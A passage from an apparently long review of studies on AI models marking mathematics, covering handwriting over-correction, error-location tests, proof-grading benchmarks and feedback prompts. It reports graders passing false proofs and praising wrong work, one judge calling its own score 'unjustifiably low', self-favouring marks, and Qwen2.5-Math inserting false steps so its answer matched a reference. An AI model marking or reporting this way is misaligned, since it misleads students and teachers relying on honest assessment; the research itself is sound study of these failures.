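The DiploMat equations are clean, single lines on a white background. When the researchers degraded the images to resemble poor scans, seven of the ten open models met the criterion, but the test required eight. Total repairs fell from 431 to 235, partly because fewer misreadings still had the form of an equation.

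Models wrote the correct value more often when reading photographs of whole solutions. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama took 232 handwritten solutions from the collection behind *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025), each with one wrong whole number planted after an equals sign. Depending on the model, 7% to 32% of readings had the correct number instead. Across all ten models, the correct number appeared in 1,040 of 6,960 readings, while a comparison number equally far from the written one appeared in only 3.

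The researchers couldn't calculate a ratio for the photographs because they had no images of the same digits in correct solutions, which they needed to measure ordinary misreadings. Still, random misreading is very unlikely to explain 1,040 against 3. A longer solution may also contain more clues to the right number than a single equation.

*When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (2026) compares 15 models on the same collection and shows why standard scores miss the problem. BLEU, a common measure, counts how many short sequences of words or symbols a transcription shares with the original, so a page-long transcription that changes only 3 + 2 = 6 to 3 + 2 = 5 would score almost perfectly. The study's measure, PINK, uses a language model to grade the transcription and deduct marks for over-correction. Under PINK, GPT-4o dropped sharply in the ranking and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful. Human experts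 preferred PINK's judgements 55.0% of the time and BLEU's 39.5%, a fairly modest margin.

### Describing wrong work as though it were right

Over-correction can also affect descriptions of drawings. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of school pupils' handwritten and hand-drawn work. Teachers wrote questions and answers about each pupil's work, and two language models generated more from the teachers' descriptions. Every model described work with mistakes less accurately than work without them. Among responses to the same problem, the gap was between 6 and 10 percentage points.

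To check whether the models did worse on incorrect work because those pages were messier, the lead author redrew 336 responses neatly on a digital canvas, keeping the pupils' mistakes. The four models in this test still did worse on the incorrect work, by 4 to 10 points.

The researchers found that when the models wrongly described incorrect work, between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the descriptions matched what most pupils with correct solutions had done. In one example, a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and the model answered 9, the number in a correct solution.

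This is weaker evidence than DiploMat's because it lacks an estimate of how often a wrong answer would match a correct solution by chance. Some questions also made the mistake more likely. One asked how many dots a pupil had included in an array when the pupil hadn't drawn one, and the model gave the number from a correct solution. A teacher who uses one list of questions for a whole class could easily cause the same error.

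### Attempts to prevent it

Telling a model not to correct anything is the easiest remedy, but it helps less reliably than the Irvine example suggests. In DiploMat, the researchers added a sentence telling the models to copy each equation as written, including any mistakes. All ten open models then made fewer repairs, but six still met the criterion for over-correction. The rate fell from 6.8% to zero for Gemma-4-12B, but only from 8.0% to 6.2% for Qwen3.5-4B. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports that an instruction not to correct also helped only partly with ordinary text containing deliberate errors, reducing rewriting by roughly 30–50% in two small models.

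Cropping each symbol and having the model read it alone removes the arithmetic. Six models then fell below the criterion, but accuracy on true equations dropped by 24 to 85 percentage points because the models lost the context that helps them read unclear digits. Asking for the equation one position at a time was even worse. The models lost track of the position, and none transcribed more than 3.6% of the true equations exactly.

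Further training worked better. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama trained three open models on 3,000 true and false equations, with the written symbols as the correct output. This reduced repairs but made the models much worse at reading other mathematical expressions. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 general expressions, repairs fell to about 0.7% to 2% of readings, and the models also became more accurate on true equations and general expressions.

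The researchers don't count the mixed training as a success, because ordinary misreadings also fell, which left the drop in O/E uncertain. The ratio is useful for finding the cause of the repairs, but a teacher should care more about how many wrong answers the model transcribes as right ones, and that number fell substantially. However, the training errors were all in the results of equations, and only one of the three models also improved on errors in the numbers being added or multiplied.

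The researchers also blocked seven open models from using the digits on the left-hand side of an equation from the equals sign onward. Repairs fell from 1.1–7.3% of readings to 0.2–2.7%, usually with little loss of accuracy. Four of the seven still met the criterion. This method requires access to the model's internals, so a teacher using a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

Giving the model the expected answer can make over-correction worse. Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, tested this on 61 university exams in which students entered each answer as a single capital letter. With the correct letters in the prompt, GPT-5.2 misread fewer right answers as wrong (27 instead of 144), but the number of wrong answers it read as right rose from 5 to 80, about 11% of all wrong answers. That number rose from 1 to 193 (about 26%) for Grok-4.3, but only from 1 to 11 for Gemini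 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Reading a letter is much simpler than reading algebra, but the result complicates the advice to give a marker the correct solution. In the Durham tests, every model marked typed answers more accurately when given correct solutions. With handwriting, the same solution could influence how the model reads the student's work. Transcribing the page first and supplying the solution only for marking would avoid that risk, although a model can still work out the expected answer from the question.

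Grabowski was willing to accept the extra leniency for Gemini, because students would complain about wrongly lost marks and the remaining errors would be in their favour. That may be reasonable for an exam total, but it would not suit homework feedback, where a student needs to know when an answer is wrong.

### Misreadings that change the mark

Most misreadings make no difference to the mark. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, measured this on 513 handwritten homework solutions from a university circuits course. Experts prepared accurate transcriptions, six models produced their own, and GPT-5.1 marked from each version. The last column below is the average number of misreadings per solution multiplied by the share of misreadings that led to a marking error.

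| Transcribing model | Solutions with a misreading | Misreadings per solution | Share causing a marking error | Such misreadings per 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6% | 0.61 | 7.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 1.23 | 14.7% | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.7% | 1.38 | 16.7% | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 2.05 | 17.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 2.76 | 18.1% | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4% | 2.79 | 19.6% | 55 |

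The better transcribers made fewer misreadings, and a smaller share of those affected the marking. The number that affected the marking therefore differs about elevenfold between the first and last rows, although the total number of misreadings differs less than fivefold.

These figures cover every kind of misreading, including misread circuit diagrams, and Sun and colleagues report that the misreadings mostly led to wrongly deducted marks. About 72% of the solutions were correct, and changing a symbol at random usually makes correct work look wrong. Over-correction makes wrong work look correct, so it must account for only a minority of the marking errors here.

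Sun and colleagues tried to remedy misreadings by having GPT-5.1 look for likely ones in every solution that had lost marks, then mark the solution again or send it to a teaching assistant. On a separate set of 821 solutions, exact agreement with the expert's deductions rose from 66.9% to 75.8% when GPT-5.1 was the transcriber, and people had to re-mark only 4.4% of solutions. But this procedure would never have checked a solution whose only mistake had disappeared in transcription, because that solution would have kept full marks.

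Misreading can be the largest source of error even with strong models. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) reports results for three models on five questions. Transcription errors outnumbered errors in applying the mark scheme in 14 of the 15 model-question combinations.

### Typed work and accurate transcriptions

Over-correction of handwriting can't explain why chatbots accept wrong typed work. A model can copy a typed line exactly and still judge it wrongly. The chatbots that praised GPT-4's electric-field solution in 2024, for example, received it as text, so there was no handwriting to misread.

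With handwritten scripts, it is often hard to tell whether the model misread the working or misjudged it. In the London study, GPT-4o marked perfect handwritten scripts well and imperfect ones badly. Over-correction would produce that pattern, and GPT-4o did badly on over-correction in *When VLMs 'Fix' Students*. But GPT-4o also over-marked weak typed solutions, so misreading may not be why it over-marked the handwritten ones.

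Models also made many marking errors when they had accurate transcriptions. GPT-5.1 still disagreed with the expert marker in 10.5% of cases about whether a circuit homework solution contained any mistake when it worked from the experts' transcriptions, compared with 12.1% when it used Gemini 3 Pro's. Lucy and colleagues found much the same with school pupils' work. Teachers' written descriptions of the images helped models answer questions about mistakes, but those answers were still less accurate than the models' answers to other kinds of question without the descriptions.

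## Tests that ask a model to find the wrong step

A model can read a page correctly and still miss an error on it. The total mark it gives doesn't show whether it missed the error or detected it without deducting marks. To find out which happened, researchers test models on solutions in which the error's location is already known.

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used two collections of wrong solutions in which annotators had marked the first wrong step. VtG has 1,002 solutions to school word problems, with about six steps each. The test set of PRM800K has 2,077 solutions to more advanced problems, with about 13 steps each. Srivatsa and colleagues call both sets student solutions, but language models wrote them.

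Six models from 2024 had to identify the first wrong step in a solution. They were given only the problem and the wrong solution, then a reference solution as well, and then a corrected version of the wrong solution instead of the reference. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they identified this step correctly.

| Model | VtG: alone | With reference | With corrected version | PRM800K: alone | With reference | With corrected version |
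|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Picking a step at random would find the error 18% of the time on VtG and 10% on PRM800K. Given the reference solution, even the best model, Google's LearnLM, misidentified the incorrect step in over a third of the school problems and half of the harder ones.

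These figures are not false acceptance rates, because every solution was wrong and the prompt asked the models to find the error. An answer that was one step off scored the same as one that was far off. Some of those near misses may be disagreements about where an error begins. When the error was a misreading of the question, the models tended to name a much later step than the annotators did, perhaps the one where the misreading first produced a wrong number. When a solution left out a variable or added one, they tended to name a slightly earlier step.

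### Correcting the student's solution first

The corrected version is meant to solve the problem of two solutions that take different routes. Take the script that turned (x + 3)² = 10x + 9 into x² + 9 = 10x + 9. If the reference solution sets u = x + 3, it shares almost no lines with the script, and comparing the two shows little except that the final answers differ. A corrected version keeps the student's route:

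1. (x + 3)² = 10x + 9
2. x² + 6x + 9 = 10x + 9
3. x² = 4x
4. x = 0 or x = 4

The first line that differs from the student's is line 2, which is where the student dropped the 6x.

In the experiment, a model received the reference solution and the wrong solution, and rewrote the wrong one with as few changes as possible. It then compared the original with its rewrite. Llama 3 70B gained most, improving by 12 points on VtG over its result with the reference. GPT-4o gained only one point on VtG but almost six on PRM800K. LearnLM's results barely changed. Google had trained it to find mistakes and give feedback, so it may already have made good use of the reference.

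The method fails if the rewrite is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse with a corrected version than without one, and on VtG it fell to random guessing. It often left the first error in place and added false deductions later so that the final answer matched the reference. In one such case, it did the step correctly when solving the problem by itself. Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 rewrites by hand and found that most models' corrections were accurate in over 93% of cases, compared with about 70% for Qwen's.

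They also found that whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it would find the error in a wrong solution to it. In the comparisons between models described earlier, better solvers were usually better markers. The two findings are compatible because most of these models could solve nearly all the school problems, leaving few unsolved ones to compare.

### Planted errors and students' errors

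In January 2025, *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* introduced FERMAT, a collection of handwritten solutions that provides an earlier baseline. The researchers took correct solutions to 609 problems, mostly from school textbooks, and had GPT-4o write several versions of each, planting a different specified kind of error in each version. They checked the results, and 43 people copied them out by hand and photographed them. The errors include wrong arithmetic, swapped operators and false identities such as (a + b)² = a² + b², the mistake in the quadratic script. Of the 2,244 pages, 340 contain only a harmless change, such as a renamed variable, which a marker should let pass.

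Nine vision-language models tried to detect, locate and correct the errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best correction score, 77%. The test accepted any valid route to the right answer, so Gemini could have solved some problems afresh without finding the error. Models located errors more accurately when the researchers replaced the handwriting with print or typed text, so part of the difficulty was reading the handwriting.

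When researchers plant an error in a solution, they know the correct verdict, but they also decide how easy the error is to spot. In 80 of FERMAT's solutions, a false intermediate step has no effect on the lines after it, so the next line contradicts it and a marker can notice the mismatch without redoing any algebra. In another 108, the later lines carry the error forward, as in the quadratic script. These are a more realistic test, because a student who drops a term will usually continue from the line they wrote. Planted errors also appear in otherwise clean textbook solutions, whereas a real script may contain several mistakes and skip the steps that would explain them.

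A model that misses a planted false identity could miss the same identity in a student's script, but the share of errors it misses in FERMAT won't match the share it misses in a class. Errors written by language models have a similar limitation, and the findings of Mao and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues suggest that such errors bias the result in opposite directions.

### Marking university proofs

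A proof question states its conclusion, so a marker can't compare final answers and has to judge the argument. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested this with 272 university problems in ten areas, from differential equations to graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counted as a pass. Seven models then marked the same proofs using mark schemes the experts had revised. One of the seven, Gemini 3 Pro, had also written some of the proofs.

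The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table gives results for the three judges whose false acceptance rates Gonzalez and colleagues discuss. The false rejection rates for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro are calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
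| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but it passed two in five of the proofs that they failed. It also failed enough good proofs to bring its pass rate back down near theirs. Anyone who checked only the overall pass rate would have picked it as the best judge.

Some of these false acceptances are disagreements about standards. One expert gave a GPT-5 Pro proof 0.75 while calling it "in my view the best solution". The expert's objections included a missing reference for the fact that the real numbers are uncountable. A judge who gave that proof 0.9 would count as accepting flawed work. The 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro therefore overstates how often it missed a mathematical error, though the published figures don't show by how much.

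The gap between the judges' marks and the experts' also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts, who were more willing to accept standard steps that the proof left unstated. Llama and Qwen tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were below 0.2, so formatting can explain only a small part of their leniency.

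Gonzalez and colleagues asked each judge for a score alone and only afterwards for a justification, so the two could disagree. Qwen 2.5 Max gave 0.25 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof of a statement about minimum spanning trees, then wrote that the proof was correct and the score "unjustifiably low". The score was closer to the truth, since half of the statement was false and an expert had given Claude's attempt to prove it 0.0.

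Sometimes a judge gave too many marks even though it had noticed what was wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro gave up to 0.5 to submissions that contained only the question and an error message, while commenting that there was no proof. In a problem about function spaces, it explained exactly why the proposed function failed but still gave half marks.

### The false claim about K[x, y]

In one algebra problem, six judges gave a score of 0.9 to a proof containing a plainly false sentence. The problem was about K[x, y], the polynomials in x and y with coefficients in a field K, such as the rational numbers. Judging by the comments, the task was to prove that treating a polynomial p as zero gives an integral domain exactly when p is irreducible. An integral domain is a system in which two non-zero elements never multiply to zero, and an irreducible polynomial can't be split into simpler factors.

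DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof included the claim that K[x, y] is a principal ideal domain. An ideal is a set of polynomials that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any polynomial. It is principal if it consists of all the multiples of a single polynomial, and in a principal ideal domain every ideal is principal.

To see that K[x, y] fails this test, take all the polynomials with no constant term, such as x, y and 3x² + xy. Adding two of them never creates a constant term, and neither does multiplying one of them by another polynomial, so they form an ideal. If they were all multiples of one polynomial, it would have to divide both x and y. Only non-zero constants do, because a divisor of x can't contain y and a divisor of y can't contain x. But the ideal contains no non-zero constants, so no single polynomial generates it.

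The claim would have been true with one variable. *A Concise Course in Galois Theory* (2026) lists the polynomials in x over a field as a principal ideal domain. It also gives a counterexample much like the one above. In the ring of polynomials in x with integer coefficients, no single polynomial generates the ideal generated by x and 2.

GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 and Qwen 2.5 Max all gave the proof 0.9, and none of their published comments mentions the false claim. Several models' comments included praise for the proof's use of unique factorisation, the property that every polynomial splits into irreducible factors in essentially one way. K[x, y] does have this property. Qwen's comments included a complaint that the proof had not mentioned it, although the proof did so in brackets after the false claim.

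The argument requires only unique factorisation at that point, so the step would still hold if the false claim were deleted. A human marker could reasonably point out the mistake and still give most of the credit. The judges were wrong to describe the argument as sound, which would have left a student believing something false about K[x, y].

The expert gave the proof 0.0, partly because the statement itself was false. As worded in the judges' comments, the statement fails only for p = 0. Treating 0 as zero leaves K[x, y] unchanged, and K[x, y] is an integral domain, but 0 is not irreducible. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out that constants needed separate treatment. Gonzalez and colleagues present the case as judges rewarding fake algebra in support of a falsehood, which is too strong for a statement with one exception. The comments also show the claim about principal ideals in only one of the five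 proofs.

### Competition proofs with and without a mark scheme

*QEDBENCH* gave its judges a mark scheme every time. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested judges without one. Their ProofBench collection has 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The table shows how many points each judge's average mark was above or below the experts' average.

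| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Mark scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a mark scheme or a reference solution, every judge was too generous. Judges were most lenient with weak work, as was also the case with physics solutions. OpenAI's o3 gave proofs worth 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than when it had both documents, so its unaided marks were closer to the middle of the scale.

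A reference solution helped much less than a mark scheme. This makes sense for proofs, because knowing one complete argument doesn't tell a marker how many marks half of a different argument deserves. Adding the reference to the mark scheme made every judge more generous, though it is less clear why. This cancelled o3's slight harshness but made the other five judges less accurate.

The mark scheme helps partly because the model and the experts follow the same conventions. The experts marked with the same schemes as the model, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts'. A scheme can therefore improve agreement about partial credit without helping a model find more errors.

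The best system, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 marks, each made with both documents. Its marks were within one point of the experts' on 77.7% of proofs. Two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When ProofGrader picked from 16 proofs of the same problem, the experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for perfect choices. It gave some proofs too many marks because they followed the structure of the mark scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though a central claim was false.

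Ma and colleagues also checked whether judges favour their own work. Given both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-marked its own proofs by 1.42 points, R1's by 0.45 and o3's not at all. The o3 judge showed no such bias. In *QEDBENCH*, judges treated their own model family and others almost identically, so it seems that only some models favour their own work.

### High accuracy, and ways to get it without reading the proof

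Some models grade proofs almost as accurately as humans. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, eight times on each of 292 competition proofs. The majority verdict matched the human labels on 87.7% of the proofs, while the human labellers' own accuracy was estimated at 90.4%.

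Yet Mahdavi and colleagues reached 65% on the same proofs, beating GPT-4.1, with a rule that involves no mathematics. The rule fails any proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", passes any other proof that contains three hyphens in a row, and fails the rest. It works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts reached 75%. A score of about 75% on this test is therefore no evidence that a judge can follow a proof, though these results don't show that GPT-OSS-120B used such clues.

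The prompt made a large difference to grading on a harder set of 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. With a general-purpose prompt, the small model Qwen3-30B-A3 accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, that share rose to 58%, but the model rejected 13% of the correct proofs. Those percentages imply that the stricter prompt cut false acceptances to about a seventh of their previous number. Splitting proofs into steps and judging each step separately did not help.

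Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the model to judge proofs. It became much better at this, but the solutions it accepted to problems with numerical answers were hardly more likely to have the right answer than before the training. They suspect it had mostly learned to recognise badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications.

### Smaller models with better prompts

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that cheap models can judge proofs. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of competition proofs. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a model that passes every proof, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the newest models used as graders in any of the proof studies here, but they date from early 2026 or before,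 so the figures may understate what current models can do.

The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger ones did, but they accepted incorrect proofs more often, by 13 percentage points on average. They also changed their verdicts more often when the researchers reran the same prompt.

Naik and colleagues read the judges' explanations for passing flawed proofs and found two common patterns. In one, the judge repeated the faulty step and declared it valid. In the other, it supplied the missing argument itself and credited the proof with it, much as Gemini 3 Pro credited a student with a common ratio that wasn't on the page. One of the prompts they developed uses this second habit by requiring the judge to repair the proof, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial.

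Naik and colleagues' final method makes twelve calls to the same model. Five use a general marking prompt, and seven use prompts that each target a different kind of error, such as misused theorems or steps that don't follow. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above both larger models. When the model marked a proof three times, all three verdicts agreed 92% of the time, up from 77%. They had tuned the prompts on GPT-OSS-120B, so the gain was not limited to the model used for tuning. But the comparison did not apply the method to the larger models, and a user has to pay for twelve calls per proof.

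An earlier set of twelve prompts was designed only to find errors. GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of these prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. A teacher couldn't use the set as it stands, because some of the prompts also caused up to 37% of correct proofs to be marked wrong. GPT-5 Mini wrote the answer key of errors, using a correct proof and a mark scheme, and the researchers checked only 15 of its entries.

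They also tried the same prompts on two other small models and checked the errors those models reported against the list. About 85% matched. In the rest, the model was right that the proof was flawed but gave a different reason. Unless the model had found a second real error, a student who acted on its comment would have rewritten a correct step and left the mistake uncorrected.

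## Why feedback often gives no reasons for a step

A student who reads "correct expansion" beside a line of algebra is told the step is right but can't check why. Such comments were common in the 2024 trial at University College London, where Mok and colleagues describe the chatbots' feedback as fairly generic, with remarks such as "the solution is very well written, and the calculations are correct". GPT-4 and GPT-4o regularly discussed whole equations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two most lenient markers, mostly mentioned single symbols such as α or x, so they gave students the least to check. With only four chatbots, it's impossible to tell whether writing out more algebra improved the marking or whether the better models both marked better and wrote out more algebra.

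The comments also tended to match the marks. Solutions with full marks usually got praise, even when they contained mistakes. The chatbots may have chosen a mark and then made up a comment to suit it, or they may have missed the mistakes and so given both full marks and praise. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change the mark, keep the solution the same and see whether the comment changed. Mok and colleagues didn't do this.

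Vague praise is hard to interpret as well as hard to check. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* describes a teaching assistant built at Imperial College London. In one test, GPT-4o had to infer a grade out of 5 from a human marker's comments, without seeing the student's work. Replacing "correctly identifies" with "proves" or "constructs" could move the inferred grade from 0 to 5. A student could be just as unsure whether "correctly identifies" means the proof is complete or only that it starts from the right idea.

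### What the prompt asks for

The London prompt asked for "concise general feedback" on three solutions at once, so general remarks were a reasonable response, and the transcripts don't show that the chatbots were unable to give reasons. When the same prompt also included a mark scheme, the two published responses went through the solution item by item, and GPT-4 gave a reason for each mark it withheld. That prompt still asked for general feedback, but the mark scheme supplied a list of things to comment on.

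Yeadon and colleagues asked their models for even less: a single whole number for each answer, with no comment. This kept the comparison between models simple, but it left no record of why all five accepted the wrong force on the bottom of the swimming pool. The researchers could only infer the reason from the answers.

For the student who expanded (x + 3)² as x² + 9, a model that may return only a mark can write 0 or 1, and one that must comment briefly can write just "correct expansion" or "error in expansion". Only a model that must show its working has to write x² + 6x + 9, which anyone can compare with the student's line.

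Teachers sometimes have a good reason not to ask a chatbot to show its working. In homework feedback, the expansion gives away the correction, and the Imperial prompt includes instructions to be concise and not to output a revised solution. A model that can't reason privately must then solve the problem and comment on the student's attempt without writing the solution down. The Imperial researchers avoided this problem by having the model do some of the work in a separate step that students don't see.

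Human markers often give no reasons either. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 30 submissions from a proof-based undergraduate course at a private US institution. Two teaching assistants and OpenAI's o3-mini marked each submission, and 13 other teaching assistants compared the feedback without knowing who had written it. In 112 of the 325 comparisons, neither human marker had written any feedback. A tick beside a correct line is also an unsupported correctness claim, although a student can usually ask a human marker to explain it.

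Chatbots do not always give generic praise. In that study, o3-mini wrote at length even about correct work. The assistants found this unnecessary, but they valued the detail when a proof had major errors. In the 81 comparisons where both human markers had commented, the assistants ranked o3-mini's feedback first 28 times, more often than any other option, and last 23 times.

### Giving the verdict before the working

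A model writes from left to right, so the order of its output determines what can influence the verdict. Let s be the student's script, v the verdict and r the written reasons. If the verdict comes first, the probability of the whole output is

p(v | s) × p(r | s, v)

The verdict depends only on the script (and the prompt), and the reasons depend on both the script and the verdict. If the reasons come first, the probability is

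p(r | s) × p(v | s, r)

Suppose a student expands (x + 3)² as x² + 9. A model that begins its feedback with "correct" has not yet written any check of that answer. If it expands the bracket first, it has x² + 6x + 9 in its text, next to the student's version, when it reaches the verdict, so the verdict can depend on the reasons.

Reasons given after a verdict may support it or contradict it, as when Qwen 2.5 Max called its own score for a proof unjustifiably low. The verdict still stands unless the model withdraws it.

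The two responses to the electric-field solution that Mok and colleagues print gave the total at different points. Claude began with "Score: 11/14", then gave its feedback, a breakdown and a list of deductions. GPT-4 went through the items and put the total of 4 at the end, although it gave each item's mark before the reason. The chatbots differ in too many other ways for this pair to show that the order affected the marks. But Claude's order fits its odd arithmetic, which suggested that the total came before the deductions.

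With a reasoning model, a reply that opens with a verdict may still follow a long check that the student never sees.

### The solar installation

The usual advice is to make the model solve the problem before it judges the student's answer. *Guidelines for Prompting*, a notebook from a 2023 course for programmers, teaches this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and an invented student. The question asks for the first-year cost of a solar installation covering x square feet. Land costs $100 per square foot and panels cost $250. Maintenance costs a flat $100,000 plus $10 per square foot. The total is

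100x + 250x + 100,000 + 10x = 360x + 100,000

The student writes the maintenance cost as 100,000 + 100x instead of 100,000 + 10x, and gets a total of 450x + 100,000. For 1,000 square feet, that is $90,000 too much. The student's addition is correct, so a marker who checks only whether the total follows from the lines above it will pass the solution.

The first prompt is just a question about whether the student's solution is correct. The notebook text that follows describes the solution as incorrect and introduces a fix, which implies that GPT-3.5 had marked it correct. The second prompt instructs the model to work out its own solution and compare it with the student's before deciding whether the student's is correct. The required format is the model's solution, then "yes" or "no" for whether the two solutions match, then a grade. The prompt ends with the heading for the model's solution,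 so the model has to begin there.

This doesn't always work. In *Wrong answer on example "instructing the model to work out its own solution first"*, a post on the course's forum, a user reports that the model got the right total, 360x + 100,000, when given the second prompt. The model then answered "Yes" when asked whether this was the same as the student's solution, and graded the student "correct".

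The model did the mathematics correctly but failed at the comparison, although someone in the forum thread replied that language models are bad at mathematics. The prompt requires written working for the solution but only a one-word verdict on whether 360x and 450x are the same. A better format might make the model write both totals and subtract one from the other, so that the difference of 90x appears before the verdict. Nobody in the thread tried this. One report can't show how often the prompt fails, but it does show that a model may not use a correct solution even when its reply contains one.

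### Reasoning before marking

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether reasoning before marking helps in a pilot on their 1,151 school and textbook questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the answers once with the prompt that asked only for a number and once with an instruction to reason step by step first. The researchers also gave the number-only prompt to DeepSeek-Reasoner, which generates its own reasoning before it answers. The table shows the mean absolute error as a fraction of the marks available.

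| What the marker had | DeepSeek-V3.2, mark only | DeepSeek-V3.2, step by step | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.103 |
| Correct solution | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.125 |
| False solution | 0.369 | 0.253 | 0.391 |

The step-by-step instruction reduced the error in all three conditions. When the model had no solution, the instruction helped about as much as supplying the correct one and asking only for a mark. In the main comparison of five models, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest error when marking blind. With the instruction it would have come second, although the other models might also have improved. How models rank as markers can therefore depend on whether the prompt lets them write out their working.

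DeepSeek-Reasoner did equally well without a solution but slightly worse than the mark-only baseline when it had one. The differences are not large. With the correct solution, the extra error was equivalent to about 15 completely wrong marks across the 1,151 questions, while the step-by-step instruction saved the equivalent of about 89 in blind marking. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons privately for longer may spend more of that reasoning on comparison with the supplied solution, and so defer to it more. But they prompted the model to mark by comparison and to be strict, so DeepSeek-Reasoner may just have followed those instructions more closely.

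Step-by-step reasoning also gave only partial protection from a false solution, and the error was still more than twice as high as with no solution. The pilot provides little evidence about long derivations because most of the questions were short. It also measured only the marks, and a model can reach the right mark through faulty steps.

### Feedback that gives reasons but misses the mistake

Feedback can be detailed without being about the student's work. For *MathEDU*, Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025) had six university students solve word problems and three mathematics experts mark the 4,048 solutions. On a test set, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, had an F-score of 94.7% for judging whether solutions were correct. The F-score combines the share of correct solutions that a marker passes with the share of passed solutions that are correct. About three-quarters of the solutions were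 correct, so a marker that passed everything would score roughly 85%.

When a solution was wrong, the steps that o1-mini marked as wrong exactly matched the experts' only 42% of the time. A model can reject a wrong solution without finding the mistake, by solving the problem itself and seeing that the student's answer differs from its own.

The experts' ratings of the feedback fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 3, o1-mini averaged 1.82. It scored highest, at 2.55, with students who lacked the necessary concepts and so mostly needed an explanation of the correct solution. It scored 1.65 on calculation errors and 1.44 on unfinished answers, where it had to respond to what the student had written. GPT-4 rated the same model's feedback 4.70 on a scale from 0 to 5. The scales aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4 seems to have given more credit for length and fluency than the experts did.

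One problem concerned a plant that accepts 96 eggs for every 4 it rejects. If it had accepted 12 more eggs out of the same total, the ratio would have been 99 to 1, and the student had to find the total. The teacher's comment was that the student's equation ignored the new ratio, and it gave the right equation:

(0.96x + 12) : (0.04x − 12) = 99 : 1

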